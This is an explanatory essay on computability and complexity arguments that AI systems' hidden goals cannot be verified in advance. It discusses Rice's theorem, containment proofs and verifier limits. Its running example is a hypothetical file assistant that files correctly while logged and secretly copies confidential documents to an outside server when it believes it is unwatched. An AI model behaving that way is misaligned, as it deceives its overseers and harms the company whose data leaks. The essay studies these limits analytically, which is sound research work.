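# Undecidability and intractability arguments about predicting AI motives in advance

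## What does it mean to say that an AI system's motives cannot be predicted?

According to undecidability and intractability arguments, nobody can reliably find out in advance what an AI system will try to achieve. These arguments rely on results from two fields of theoretical computer science. Computability theory studies which questions a computer can answer at all, given unlimited time and memory. Complexity theory studies how quickly the time and memory needed grow as the questions get larger. The arguments matter because developers want to know, before they release a system, whether its aims conflict with theirs. If no general method could determine this, some AI safety researchers would be looking for something that does not exist.

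### How a system acquires goals that nobody wrote

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training usually starts from random weights. A program feeds the network an example, scores the output with an error measure, works out which small change to each weight would have improved the score, makes those changes and repeats the process with the next example. After many repetitions, the network does the task well. The developers choose the architecture, the data and the error measure, but no one writes a goal into the weights.

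In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a robot that learns to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its success in training is equally consistent with the aim of solving labyrinths and with a preference for red ground. A robot with that preference might start painting the floor if it were outside and had red paint.

The robot's odd preference would be obvious to anyone who saw the floor. A hidden goal is an aim that a model pursues in some circumstances and conceals when it expects to be corrected, so it is harder to notice. Scheming means behaving well in training and testing in order to keep a hidden goal and pursue it later.

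Suppose an AI assistant manages a company's files and files everything correctly while the company logs its activity. When the log is off and nothing in its input suggests that anyone will check, it copies confidential documents to an outside server. Saying that this assistant "believes" it is unwatched is shorthand for saying that its network computes something that tracks whether anyone is looking, and that its output depends on the result. In every logged test, the assistant behaves exactly as an honest one would.

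### Three prediction tasks

Someone who asks whether the assistant's motives are predictable may be asking about any of three tasks, and people on both sides of the debate often fail to distinguish them.

Deciding from the weights means giving a yes-or-no answer to whether the finished assistant has a hidden goal. The investigator has the complete file of weights and may run the assistant on any input or study the arithmetic it performs.

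Forecasting a training run happens before the assistant exists. The forecaster is given the architecture, the data, the training algorithm and the starting weights, and has to work out what goal training will produce. They have to do this without carrying out the training, since anyone could find the resulting weights that way. Even with a perfect forecast of the weights, they would still have to determine the goal from them.

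Estimating a rate means predicting how often training runs of a given kind produce a model with a hidden goal. For example, one could estimate, with a margin of error, how many of a thousand runs that differ only in their random starting weights would yield an assistant that copies documents. Insurers do something similar for house fires without knowing which house will burn. Unlike fires, hidden goals are not easy to see, so counting them requires a test that detects them with some known reliability.

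An obstacle to one task need not obstruct the others. Even if no method gives the right yes-or-no answer for every possible file of weights, researchers might still discover that about three training runs in a thousand go wrong. That figure would not settle whether the assistant now on the company's server came from one of those runs.

### Decidable questions and hard ones

An algorithm is a procedure that anyone could follow mechanically, like long division. A yes-or-no question is decidable if one algorithm gives the right answer for every input in finite time. "Is this whole number prime?" is decidable because one can try every smaller divisor. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the question of whether a program, started on a given input, will ever stop is undecidable. No single algorithm can answer it correctly for every program and input. Running the program doesn't settle every case, because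 a program that is still running after a year may stop later or never stop. Many individual cases are still easy, such as a program that prints one word and ends.

A semantic property of a program depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, not on how it computes them. For example, "never prints the client's password" is a semantic property, while "has fewer than a hundred lines" is a non-semantic one that anyone can check by counting. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. The proof shows that such an algorithm would also solve Turing's halting problem.

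If a question has only finitely many possibilities to check, an algorithm can always try them all, but this may take too long. Suppose a host has sixty guests, three large tables and a list of the pairs who have quarrelled, and wants to know whether she can seat everyone so that no quarrelling pair shares a table. There are about 4 × 10²⁸ arrangements, too many to try. Computer scientists call this problem NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that is fast on every guest list, but a yes answer has a short proof, which is a seating plan that works. A fast method for this problem would also give a fast method for every other problem whose yes answers have short proofs.

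The reverse question, whether every arrangement puts some quarrelling pair together, is coNP-complete. A no answer has a short proof (again, a plan that works), but nobody knows a way to give a short proof of a yes answer for every guest list. Questions about the assistant look similar once its inputs have a maximum length. A single input on which it copies documents shows that it is not harmless, but showing that it is harmless on every input takes far more work, unless its structure allows a shortcut.

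Both labels describe the worst case, the hardest instance of a problem. The average case, a typical instance drawn from a stated distribution, may be much easier. If hardly any guests have quarrelled, almost any sensible method finds a seating plan. If four guests have all quarrelled with one another, the host can see immediately that three tables are not enough. The distribution has to be stated because the pattern of quarrels at a typical family wedding differs from that at a typical peace conference.

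### The pessimistic argument

With these terms the argument fits into four lines.

1. A learned system is a program.
2. Having a hidden goal is a non-trivial semantic property: some programs have it, others lack it, and it depends only on behaviour.
3. No algorithm decides such a property for all programs.
4. So no theory can settle in general whether a learned system has a hidden goal.

The last line refers to a theory, whereas the third refers to an algorithm. They are connected because a theory that gave the right answer for every system, by rules anyone could apply mechanically, would itself be an algorithm.

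Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives a recent and full version of the argument. He defines an alignment property as a set of functions, so that a system is safe if the function it computes belongs to the set, and then applies Rice's theorem directly. He prefers "unverifiable" to "undecidable" because the question is decidable for one fixed, finite system, but answering it takes impossibly long in the worst case. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, draws a similar distinction. She finds that the question is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems for feedforward networks, which pass each input through a fixed series of steps, and undecidable for architectures that can run any program.

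In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the theorem that no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but argue that engineers can build provably aligned systems from operations already proved to be aligned.

Each step needs its own test. Premise 1 is true of any network that runs on a computer, but Rice's theorem concerns programs with no limit on time or memory, so it leaves open how hard the question is for a network of fixed size. Premise 2 depends on whether a hidden goal is the kind of property the theorem covers, since two assistants with identical outputs might conceivably have different aims. Premise 3 is a proved theorem, but one still has to show how it leads to a claim about alignment. The step to line 4 raises the question of whether a theorem about all programs implies anything about one trained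 model. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, objects that researchers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones.

If that objection succeeds, a pessimist can still argue that prediction takes too much computation. It then matters whether hidden behaviour can evade every efficient detector and whether ordinary training would ever produce such behaviour. All four lines of argument are about deciding from the weights. A pessimist about forecasting a training run needs a separate argument that nobody can know the result without carrying out the training. If the aim is only to estimate a rate, the pessimist must show that the impossibility results also apply to probabilistic predictions.

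### Who argues this way, and how strongly

Gumbau Mezquita credits the term "unverifiability" to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) cites Rice's theorem, but he sets out to prove a claim about actions, which is that nobody can precisely and consistently predict what a smarter-than-human system will do, even knowing its final goals. He argues that a person who could predict all the system's decisions could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter. This proof barely concerns motives. In his own example, the makers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its next move, but they knew that it would try to win. He also accepts that statistical prediction can do better than chance.

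Yampolskiy goes further on control. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves average cases to future work. He grants that a program for playing noughts and crosses is fully verifiable. He focuses on the worst case because anyone who solved it could also handle the simpler variants, and because he expects advancing technology to force people to face it eventually. Where the potential impact is existential, he writes, "there is no such thing as partial safety". By the time of his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*, he was saying of a safe superintelligence that "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist", according to the publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*. In the same announcement, he says that effort can make AI safer, though never completely safe.

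The two statements are consistent because he sets a very high standard for control. In a podcast interview that *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks into premises, he compares permanent control to a "perpetual safety machine", which would be the most complex software ever written and would have to run without bugs for a century or more. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such results, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) conclude that limits like Rice's theorem rule out guarantees of 100 per cent. They add that the proof about unpredictable actions does not rule out imperfect predictions that are good enough to use, but they do not say how much predictability would be enough.

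Forrest Landry, a philosopher and writer, makes the stronger claim that predicting what an AI system will do is impossible even in principle. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 181*, a podcast recorded the week GPT-4 came out, he argues from Rice's theorem, which he illustrates with a message from an alien civilisation. No method can determine for every possible message whether it is harmless before anyone reads it, as a virus scanner tries to do with a document. He also says that a general AI is guaranteed not to be aligned with human interests. Remmelt Ellen, who has restated Landry's reasoning for AI safety researchers, likewise holds that no method of control could keep a self-sustaining AI safe in the long run.

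Rice's theorem is no evidence that every powerful AI system is unsafe. It applies to safety only if some programs are safe and others are not, so anyone who invokes it has already granted that safe programs exist, even if only trivial ones. The theorem then implies only that no algorithm can tell the two apart in every case. Landry and Ellen rely on a separate argument about selection to conclude that every powerful system is unsafe. They think that machine components that happen to bring about the conditions for their own upkeep will persist and spread, and that those conditions will be deadly to humans. Whether that argument is right does not depend on what is decidable.

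### Arvan's argument from untested conditions

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, is equally pessimistic, but his argument does not depend on computability. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article in Scientific American, he starts from the number of situations in which people might place a language model. Any test covers a tiny part of them, and no test has given a model real power over humanity. He then compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell the truth until it gains power at midnight on 1 January 2026 and lie from then on. Everything anyone observes before that date fits both rules equally well, so he argues that researchers cannot tell which one the model has learned until it is too late. The same problem applies to the file assistant, because researchers could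 never tell the honest version from the scheming one using logged tests alone.

Arvan's argument is about limited evidence. Brcic and Yampolskiy class Rice's theorem as a limit on deduction. Their limits on induction include the difficulty, which goes back to David Hume, of using finite experience to choose among a possibly infinite set of explanations. Rice's theorem would apply even to an investigator with the complete program and unlimited time, whereas Arvan's argument applies to one who has only samples of behaviour, even if the property in question is decidable.

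An investigator who has the weights has a better chance of telling the honest assistant from the scheming one, because the two must differ internally. Only the scheming one computes whether the log is on and then acts on the result. Arvan objects that research into the inner workings of networks also draws on a tiny subset of the possible conditions. This fairly describes much of the evidence, but it does not show that someone who searched the weights for a check on the log would fail to find it.

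His argument also shows only that a bad rule is possible, not that it is probable. Infinitely many bad rules fit any set of tests, but the same is true of a bridge. Infinitely many rules fit its whole record of carrying traffic and predict that it will collapse next Tuesday. Engineers trust the bridge because they have grounds for thinking some rules far more likely than others. Brcic and Yampolskiy make a similar point about the "no free lunch" theorems, which formalise the worry. These theorems treat all possible learning problems as equally likely, and they no longer apply when the problems have more structure. Training does not pick at random from all the rules that fit the data. It may favour honest assistants or scheming ones, and we can't tell which by counting the rules that fit.

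## How does Rice's theorem lead to the claim that alignment is undecidable?

Papers that apply Rice's theorem to AI reuse the structure of its proof, replacing the general property with "harmful" or "misaligned". The proof relies on Turing's earlier result on the halting problem.

### The halting problem

Suppose a program H could take the text of any program and any input, and always answer correctly whether that program will stop on that input. We could then use H to write another program, C. Given the text of a program p, C uses H to find out whether p stops when its input is its own text. If H answers yes, C loops forever, and if H answers no, C stops. When C runs on its own text, it therefore loops forever if H answers that it will stop, and stops if H answers that it will loop forever. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it also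 rules out methods that nobody has invented yet.

### The proof of Rice's theorem

Computer scientists usually prove that a new problem is undecidable by a reduction, which means showing that a solution to it would also solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita states the theorem for alignment in the standard notation. Number all programs and write φₓ for the function that program number x computes. This function may have no value for some inputs, because the program may never stop on them. Let P be the set of functions that count as aligned. If P is non-trivial, no algorithm can take an arbitrary x and decide whether φₓ is in P. (He uses the same theorem to argue that no algorithm can tell whether a safe system will stay safe when it modifies itself.)

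The proof starts with a program that loops forever on every input and therefore computes the empty function, which has no values. We can assume that the empty function is not in P. If it is, we can prove the theorem for the opposite property instead, because an algorithm that decides one property also decides the other if we swap yes and no. Because P is non-trivial, some program b computes a function in P.

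For any program a and any input i, we can write a new program t. On an input j, t first runs a on i and throws away the result. It then runs b on j and returns b's output.

If a stops on i, t always reaches its second step, so it computes the same function as b, which is in P. If a never stops on i, t never returns anything, so it computes the empty function, which is not in P. An algorithm that decided P could therefore determine from the text of t whether a stops on i, which no algorithm can do for every a and i. This argument only requires writing the text of t, not running it, so it works even if t would run forever.

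The proof depends on P being a semantic property. The texts of t and b differ, so if a stops, t has P only because it gives the same outputs as b.

### A program that is unsafe only if another program stops

For the assistant that manages a company's files, suppose "safe" means that it never copies confidential documents to an outside server. A program that loops forever without doing anything is safe in this sense, so the second step has to be something unsafe:

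```
program TEST(j):
    simulate a on input i, with no access to files or network
    copy the confidential documents to the outside server
```

The input j makes no difference. The simulation has no access to anything outside it, so only the last line of TEST can do harm, and TEST reaches that line only if a stops on i. TEST is therefore unsafe exactly when a stops on i, so a perfect safety checker that read the text of TEST would solve the halting problem.

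Such a checker could settle open problems in mathematics. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, and mathematicians are still trying to prove it. Let a be a program that goes through these even numbers in order and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. TEST is safe if Goldbach was right and unsafe if he was wrong, so the checker would settle the conjecture by classifying TEST correctly.

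A blog post, *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), applies the argument to language models. Its author imagines a checker that can tell whether a language model will ever advocate violence, then constructs a simple "language model" that simulates another program. It writes a harmless sentence describing each step of that program, and if the program stops, it writes a sentence advocating violence. The author concludes that even preventing language models from advocating violence is impossible, but the proof shows only that a perfect checker is impossible. A model that can only print "Good morning", for example, plainly never advocates violence. The author also calls perfect alignment a straw man, since most alignment researchers are trying to reduce risk.

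### Harm and containment

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the same reduction to a system far more intelligent than any human. CSER responded to the paper after it drew a lot of press attention.

The paper divides containment into two problems. The harming problem is to compute a function Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if running program R on input D will harm humans and "false" if it won't. For a superintelligent machine, D is the state of the world. The control problem is to compute a function Control(R, D), which blocks the run if Harm returns "true" and allows it otherwise. A machine is containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in all other cases. A strategy that blocks everything would prevent all harm but would not count as containment. The paper notes that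 the most secure method could make the AI useless.

The proof uses a program called HaltHarm, which runs a program T on an input I and then runs HarmHumans(), a routine that harms humans and finishes in finite time. HaltHarm is TEST with a different last line. Harm would have to return "true" for HaltHarm and the pair (T, I) exactly when T stops on I. Computing Harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no algorithm can do it. No algorithm can compute Control either, because we could then compute Harm by checking which runs Control blocks.

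HaltHarm is a single fixed program, and T and I are part of its input. The investigator can know all of its code and still have no general way to tell which inputs will lead to harm. Rice's theorem, by contrast, is about what a program does across all its inputs.

The paper also claims that a harm checker would have to simulate the program in isolation. The proof doesn't depend on this claim, which isn't true in general. For example, a checker can tell without simulation that a program with no instruction for sending data will never send any.

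Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the system can simulate a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program it receives as data, so the system can run any program as a subroutine. They also assume that the system's possible inputs include all the inputs of such a machine and that it has at least one way of harming humans. The ability to run any program is not exotic. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine.

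Even so, the assumption does not make the harm question undecidable for every such system. Suppose an assistant runs any code that staff give it inside a sealed test environment, reports the result and never opens an outside connection, although it could. It can run any program and is capable of harm, but it is harmless on every input, so a checker that always answers "harmless" is right about it. Proving the question undecidable for a particular system requires the further premise that, for every T and I, one can find an input on which the system does harm exactly when T stops on I. An assistant that obeys every instruction would satisfy this premise, since someone could tell it to run T on I and send out the files when T finishes.

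*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* similarly concludes from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. If a system can run any program, some question about it is undecidable, such as whether it will ever finish on a given input. It does not follow that the question about harm is undecidable. Yampolskiy, himself a pessimist, notes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs".

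### A model that does the opposite of what its verifier predicts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, the journal version of their 2024 preprint, give a proof closer to the contrary program C. They start with a judge, a program J that takes an input i and an output o and returns 1 if o is acceptable for i and 0 if it isn't. The judge must be non-trivial, which here means it rejects at least one input-output pair and accepts at least one output for every input. A model M is aligned if J accepts its output on every input. They then suppose there is a verifier V, a program that reads the code of any model and of the judge and always correctly decides whether the model is aligned.

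The next step is to construct a model M′ that runs V on M′'s own code. If V returns "aligned", then on at least one input M′ gives an output that J rejects. If V returns "misaligned", M′ gives an output that J accepts. Either way V is wrong about M′, so V cannot exist.

The "misaligned" case needs more care than the paper gives it. In the paper, M′ behaves like some ordinary model on most inputs, but if that model gave even one bad output, V's verdict of "misaligned" would be correct. M′ must therefore give an acceptable output on every input in this case. It can try outputs one after another until J accepts one, and the second condition on J guarantees that the search succeeds.

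M′ can contain its own code without circularity. According to the paper, a running program can copy its instructions from the part of memory that holds them. Any program can also obtain its own text without reading it from anywhere, by using the technique behind quines, which are programs that print their own text.

Melo and colleagues also give a formal proof by reduction, in which a model first simulates another program and becomes aligned only if that program stops. The proof assumes that a model that never answers is misaligned. Someone who considers silence harmless can reach the same conclusion by putting a rejected output after the simulation, as in TEST.

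They call the question that V would answer the "inner alignment problem", using the term in its usual sense, as the question of whether a trained model pursues the objective its developers specified or has learned another one that merely agreed with it during training. Their theorem instead states that for every computable, non-trivial judge J, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program M and always answer correctly whether J accepts M's output on every input. The theorem doesn't involve goals, data or training algorithms, and M can be any program, including ones that no training would produce. The file assistant is misaligned in this sense if it misspells a folder name once and the judge rejects misspellings, even though it has no hidden goal. This leaves the question of whether any judge of outputs could capture a hidden goal.

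### Hasan's incompleteness result

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, tries to show that verification has a limit even when the verifier assesses only a single action. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because it has no pattern that a shorter program could use.

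In Hasan's set-up, x is an instance, which combines an input, the system's output and the policy that the output should satisfy. For a self-driving car, these might be the sensor readings, a braking command and a rule about minimum stopping distance. The verifier is a formal theory T, a set of axioms and rules for proving statements. T is sound, meaning it proves only true statements, and a computer can list all its proofs. The verifier certifies an instance if T contains a proof that the instance complies with its policy. Hasan claims that every such verifier has a level of complexity beyond which it cannot certify all compliant instances.

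Hasan assumes that, for some constant d and infinitely many lengths m, at least 2ᵐ⁻ᵈ of the 2ᵐ strings of m bits are compliant instances. There are fewer than 2ᵐ⁻ᵈ programs shorter than m − d bits, so fewer than 2ᵐ⁻ᵈ strings have a complexity below m − d. At least one compliant instance of each of these lengths must therefore have a complexity of m − d or more, so the complexity of compliant instances has no upper limit.

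Next, suppose that for some large number n, T proves a statement of the form "x is compliant and K(x) is greater than n". A program could then search T's proofs until it finds a statement of this form, and print the x in it. The program has to contain n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, and the rest of its text is the same for every n, so if n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits. But T has proved that no program this short prints x. Since T is sound, this is a contradiction, so T cannot prove any such statement once n is large enough. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin published the core of this argument in 1974.

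The contradiction comes entirely from the part about complexity. T can't prove that x is very complex, but it may still be able to prove that x is compliant. Suppose the policy requires outputs to have an even number of characters. About half of all outputs comply, and these can be arbitrarily complex, but a verifier can certify all of them by counting characters. Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant instances whose complexity exceeds a given bound. This is false for the even-number policy and for any other policy that a program can always check, so it doesn't follow from the theorem.

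Rice's theorem concerns a program's behaviour on all inputs and requires an answer in every case, whereas Hasan's verifier assesses one input and one output and may remain silent. However, an incompleteness result does hold for programs even when the verifier may remain silent. Let a be a program that searches through T's proofs for a contradiction and stops if it finds one. Since T is sound, it contains no contradiction, so a never stops and TEST is safe. To prove that TEST is safe, T would have to prove its own consistency, and Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic can do this. Gumbau Mezquita also uses Gödel's theorem to argue that a given theory cannot prove the safety of some safe systems.

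This version of TEST can be quite a short program, but it is hard to certify because nothing limits how long a may run. Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. This is reasonable for policies that a program can check, but a system can't attach a proof in T for an instance that has none.

### What happens if the checker doesn't have to be perfect

The proofs by Rice, Alfonseca and colleagues, and Melo and colleagues rule out a checker only if it is a single procedure, works for every program, makes no errors, and always gives an answer.

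If we allow a different procedure for each program, instead of requiring one that works for all of them, a correct procedure always exists. Any particular program is either safe or unsafe, so either the procedure that always prints "safe" or the one that always prints "unsafe" is right about it. The safety of one particular program therefore can't be undecidable in the technical sense. We may not know which procedure is right, and we may need a new idea for each program to find out. But a collection of separate ideas is not an algorithm for the halting problem, so the reduction no longer leads to a contradiction.

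If the checker has to work only for some programs, it may never have to handle TEST. TEST simulates an arbitrary program that may never stop, so it does not belong to any class of programs that always finish within a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues give the example of a network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If the input has L bits, a checker can run the network on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and apply the judge to each output. This makes the question decidable, although the check would take far too long for realistic inputs. Melo and colleagues also warn that undecidability can return if the network is turned into an agent by running it in a loop until it produces a stop signal. Capping the number of steps makes the question decidable again.

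Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that engineers formally verify restricted classes of programs, for example in train scheduling. They think this can't work for a superintelligence, which would be written in a language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as its input. But the language alone doesn't make a program impossible to verify, since a program that prints one word and stops can be written in the same language. Unlimited inputs are a more serious obstacle, because even for a single program, HaltHarm, it is undecidable which inputs make it harmful.

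Restricting the length of the programs also makes the question decidable if it is about each program as a whole. There are only finitely many programs below a given length, so a table of the right answers exists, even if nobody knows how to fill it in. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with busy beavers. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that starts on a blank tape and, among all the machines with the same number of states that eventually stop, leaves the most symbols on it. For any fixed number of states, some algorithm can identify the busy beavers, but the algorithms must become more complex without limit as the number of states grows. When the paper appeared, researchers did not yet know whether about forty machines with five states would ever stop. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the five-state case in 2024. Length also matters for the model M′,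 which contains all of V's code and is therefore at least as long as V. Its existence does not show that V is wrong about any shorter program.

Allowing errors makes the task trivial unless one specifies which errors and how many. For example, a checker that calls every program unsafe never misses a dangerous one. Compilers for many programming languages use a more useful version of this idea. They reject every program that breaks strict rules about data types, including some that would have run correctly. The reduction fails for a checker that may call safe programs unsafe, because the answer "unsafe" for TEST no longer implies that a stops. Such a checker could keep people safe, but it would not contain a superintelligence in Alfonseca and colleagues' sense, because it would also block harmless runs.

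A checker that always gives an answer must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could add a list of corrections and make it perfect. Those infinitely many errors may still involve only a tiny proportion of programs. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checkers are possible, with an error rate that would at best be arbitrarily small but still positive.

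How low a halting checker's error rate can be depends on how one counts programs. *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015) defines the error rate as the proportion of inputs up to a given length on which the checker gives the wrong answer or none at all. If we instead count Turing machines by their number of states, and their tape has an end on one side, nearly all the large ones soon run off that end, so a checker that looks only for this is right about nearly all of them. But when programs are counted by length, no checker's error rate approaches zero for some general-purpose programming languages, roughly those in which programs are about as short as they could be in any other language. Neither way of counting gives the error rate for the programs that AI developers produce.

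Finally, a checker may be allowed to give no answer for some programs. It could run TEST in a simulation and report "unsafe" if the program reaches its last line. It would never be wrong, and it would eventually detect every unsafe version of TEST. If a never stops, though, the checker would run forever, and an observer couldn't tell whether it was about to report something. It could also search for a proof of safety at the same time and so certify some of the safe versions, but by Gödel's theorem it couldn't certify all of them. With a time limit, it could answer "don't know" when time runs out. A company that installed only programs certified "safe" would never install a dangerous one, but it would also reject some harmless ones, and Rice's theorem doesn't establish how many.

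## Is a hidden goal the kind of property the theorem covers?

Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, which depend on a program's outputs alone. The pessimistic argument requires that having a hidden goal be such a property. Whether it is depends on what we mean by a goal.

### Two assistants with the same outputs

Suppose the file assistant receives each request as a twenty-bit code that records what the user wants and whether the log is on, so there are 1,048,576 possible requests. One version of the assistant, the planner, contains a description of the company and the aim of getting confidential documents to an outside server. For each request, it works out the consequences of every available action and picks the one that best serves this aim. It therefore files everything correctly when the log is on, because staff would notice a copy and remove the assistant, and copies the documents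 when the log is off.

A programmer now runs the planner on every possible request, records the answers in a table and writes a second version that only looks up each request there. The second version has no description of the company and never compares two actions, but it computes the same function as the planner, so any semantic property belongs to both or to neither. If having a hidden goal is a semantic property, either the second version has a hidden goal or the planner doesn't.

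The planner can also produce the same outputs as an honest assistant. If its description of the company includes a second log that is always on, it will conclude that copying is always too risky and file correctly on every request. No semantic property then distinguishes it from an assistant without the hidden goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), an influential account of learned goals, defines "mesa-optimization" as optimization that a model's internal structure performs because it is useful for the model's task. The planner fits this description, but the table does not. Some philosophers, most famously Daniel Dennett, hold that a system has a goal if treating it as having one reliably predicts what it does. On a strict reading of this view, the table has the same goal as the planner. The usual definition of a hidden goal combines the two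 approaches, since it covers both what a model does, which we can observe, and whether it "expects" to be corrected, which depends on what it computes internally.

### If a hidden goal means harmful behaviour

A pessimist can bring hidden goals under Rice's theorem by saying that a model has one if it would do harm on some input. This property is semantic and non-trivial, so the theorem applies. But it has little to do with motives, since it covers both an assistant that sends a confidential file to the wrong person because it confuses two similar addresses and one that openly copies the documents in every session, whether the log is on or off.

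The definition also covers every possible input, including those nobody will ever send. An assistant might file documents correctly for as long as the company uses it and still have the property because one string of ten thousand random letters would make it copy them. The company cares more about the requests it will actually send.

A definition can capture more of what concealment means and still be about behaviour. We could say that a model has a hidden goal if it copies documents on some input that indicates the log is off, but never on one that indicates the log is on. This excludes the assistant that steals openly. The property is still semantic and non-trivial, so it is undecidable for arbitrary programs.

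The table has this property too, which is reasonable from the company's point of view because the table would leak exactly the same documents as the planner. The two would differ only if someone changed them. If the company gave the planner an email account, the planner might use it to send out documents, whereas the table would have no entry for the account. The assistant's present outputs don't determine the effects of such changes, so we need to know how it works to predict them.

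### If a hidden goal lies in the inner workings

Rice's theorem as stated doesn't apply to properties of how a program computes. Some of these are easy to decide. For example, we can find out whether a program stops within five steps on a given input by running it for five steps. But many others are undecidable for arbitrary programs, including whether a program ever reaches a given line. To see why, let a be any program and i any input for it, and consider this program, whose own input is a whole number j:

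```
program DRAFT(j):
    simulate a on input i for j steps
    if a has stopped:
        write a plan for copying the documents, then erase it
    return "filed correctly"
```

DRAFT stops on every j and always returns the same words, so it computes the same function whatever a and i are. If a stops after 5,000 steps, DRAFT reaches the line about the plan whenever j is at least 5,000. If a never stops, DRAFT never reaches that line. An algorithm that could always decide whether a program reaches a given line on some input would therefore solve the halting problem, even if it only had to handle programs with identical outputs. For any single j, we can run DRAFT and see whether it reaches the line. The question is undecidable because there are infinitely many values of j to try.

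The same problem arises in very simple programming languages. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, study programs that can only set a variable to zero, to another variable, or to another variable plus one, and test whether two values are equal. They prove that such programs can compute anything a computer can, and that no algorithm can decide whether a given non-trivial relation between the variables holds at a given point in the program. If the programs contain no tests, some of these questions become decidable. Karr's algorithm, for example, then finds all the linear equations, such as 2x − 3y = 1, that hold between the variables at each point.

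A definition based on inner workings could refer to what a program contains or to what happens when it runs. Suppose an assistant's code includes the whole planner, but the planner starts only under a condition that no input meets. If containing the planner counts as having a hidden goal, an investigator might find the planner by reading the code, provided it is in a recognisable form. If the planner also has to run on some input, the investigator faces the same problem as with DRAFT. The usual definition is closer to this second version, because it requires the model to pursue its aim in some circumstances.

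### Versions of Rice's theorem for how programs compute

Computer scientists have extended Rice's theorem to some properties of how programs compute. *The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (Asperti, 2008) did this for running time. Insertion sort and merge sort both put a list in order, but for a list of n items, insertion sort's running time grows in proportion to n² and merge sort's grows in proportion to n log n. Rice's theorem doesn't cover the property of sorting in time proportional to n log n, because merge sort has it and insertion sort doesn't, although they compute the same function. Asperti's version groups programs together if they compute the same function and their running times grow at the same rate. A non-trivial property is undecidable if, within each group, either every program has it or none does.

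Moyen and Simonsen, whose work Baldan and colleagues build on, need a weaker assumption. They prove that a property is undecidable if every program that computes one particular function has it and no program that computes another particular function does. For programs that compute any other function, the property may depend on their inner workings in any way.

This gives the pessimist a better second premise. On most definitions, a program that never produces output has no hidden goal, whatever it does internally, so the function it computes can be one of the two. The other must be a function that only a program with a hidden goal could compute. The planner's function doesn't qualify, because a lookup table can compute it. But a finite table can't cover an unlimited range of requests. Some may think that a system that deceives its supervisors in every new situation must have an aim, whatever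 its design. If they are right, having a hidden goal is undecidable for arbitrary programs. Others may think that a program without an aim could produce any behaviour. The theorem doesn't apply to their definition of a hidden goal, but if that definition depends on what happens when a program runs, they still have to deal with programs like DRAFT.

Baldan and colleagues extend these results beyond running time to other features of a computation. Their version of Rice's theorem requires a feature to meet two conditions. The first is roughly that we can build some of a program's inputs into its text without changing the feature. The second is that some interpreter, a program that runs other programs, preserves the feature of every program it runs. The number of variables a program uses during a run, for example, fails the first condition. Nobody has shown that goals meet both conditions, and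 doing so would require a mathematical definition of a goal. The second condition is at least plausible for goals, because an interpreter that runs the planner step by step would seem to have the planner's goal.

They also derive a result about checkers that always give an answer and never certify a program that would copy the documents. For every function, such a checker rejects at least one program that computes it. It must therefore reject even some programs that only ever print "Good morning".

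### Fox's traits of machines

In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) uses the distinction between behaviour and inner workings to argue against the pessimists. He starts by assuming that no physical device can compute anything that a Turing machine can't, which lets him treat the program of any intelligent machine as a Turing machine.

Fox defines a trait as a set of Turing machines, and a machine has the trait if it belongs to the set. (Gumbau Mezquita's alignment property, by contrast, is a set of functions.) Fox uses "semantic" in its usual sense and calls all other traits syntactic, including those about running time or memory use.

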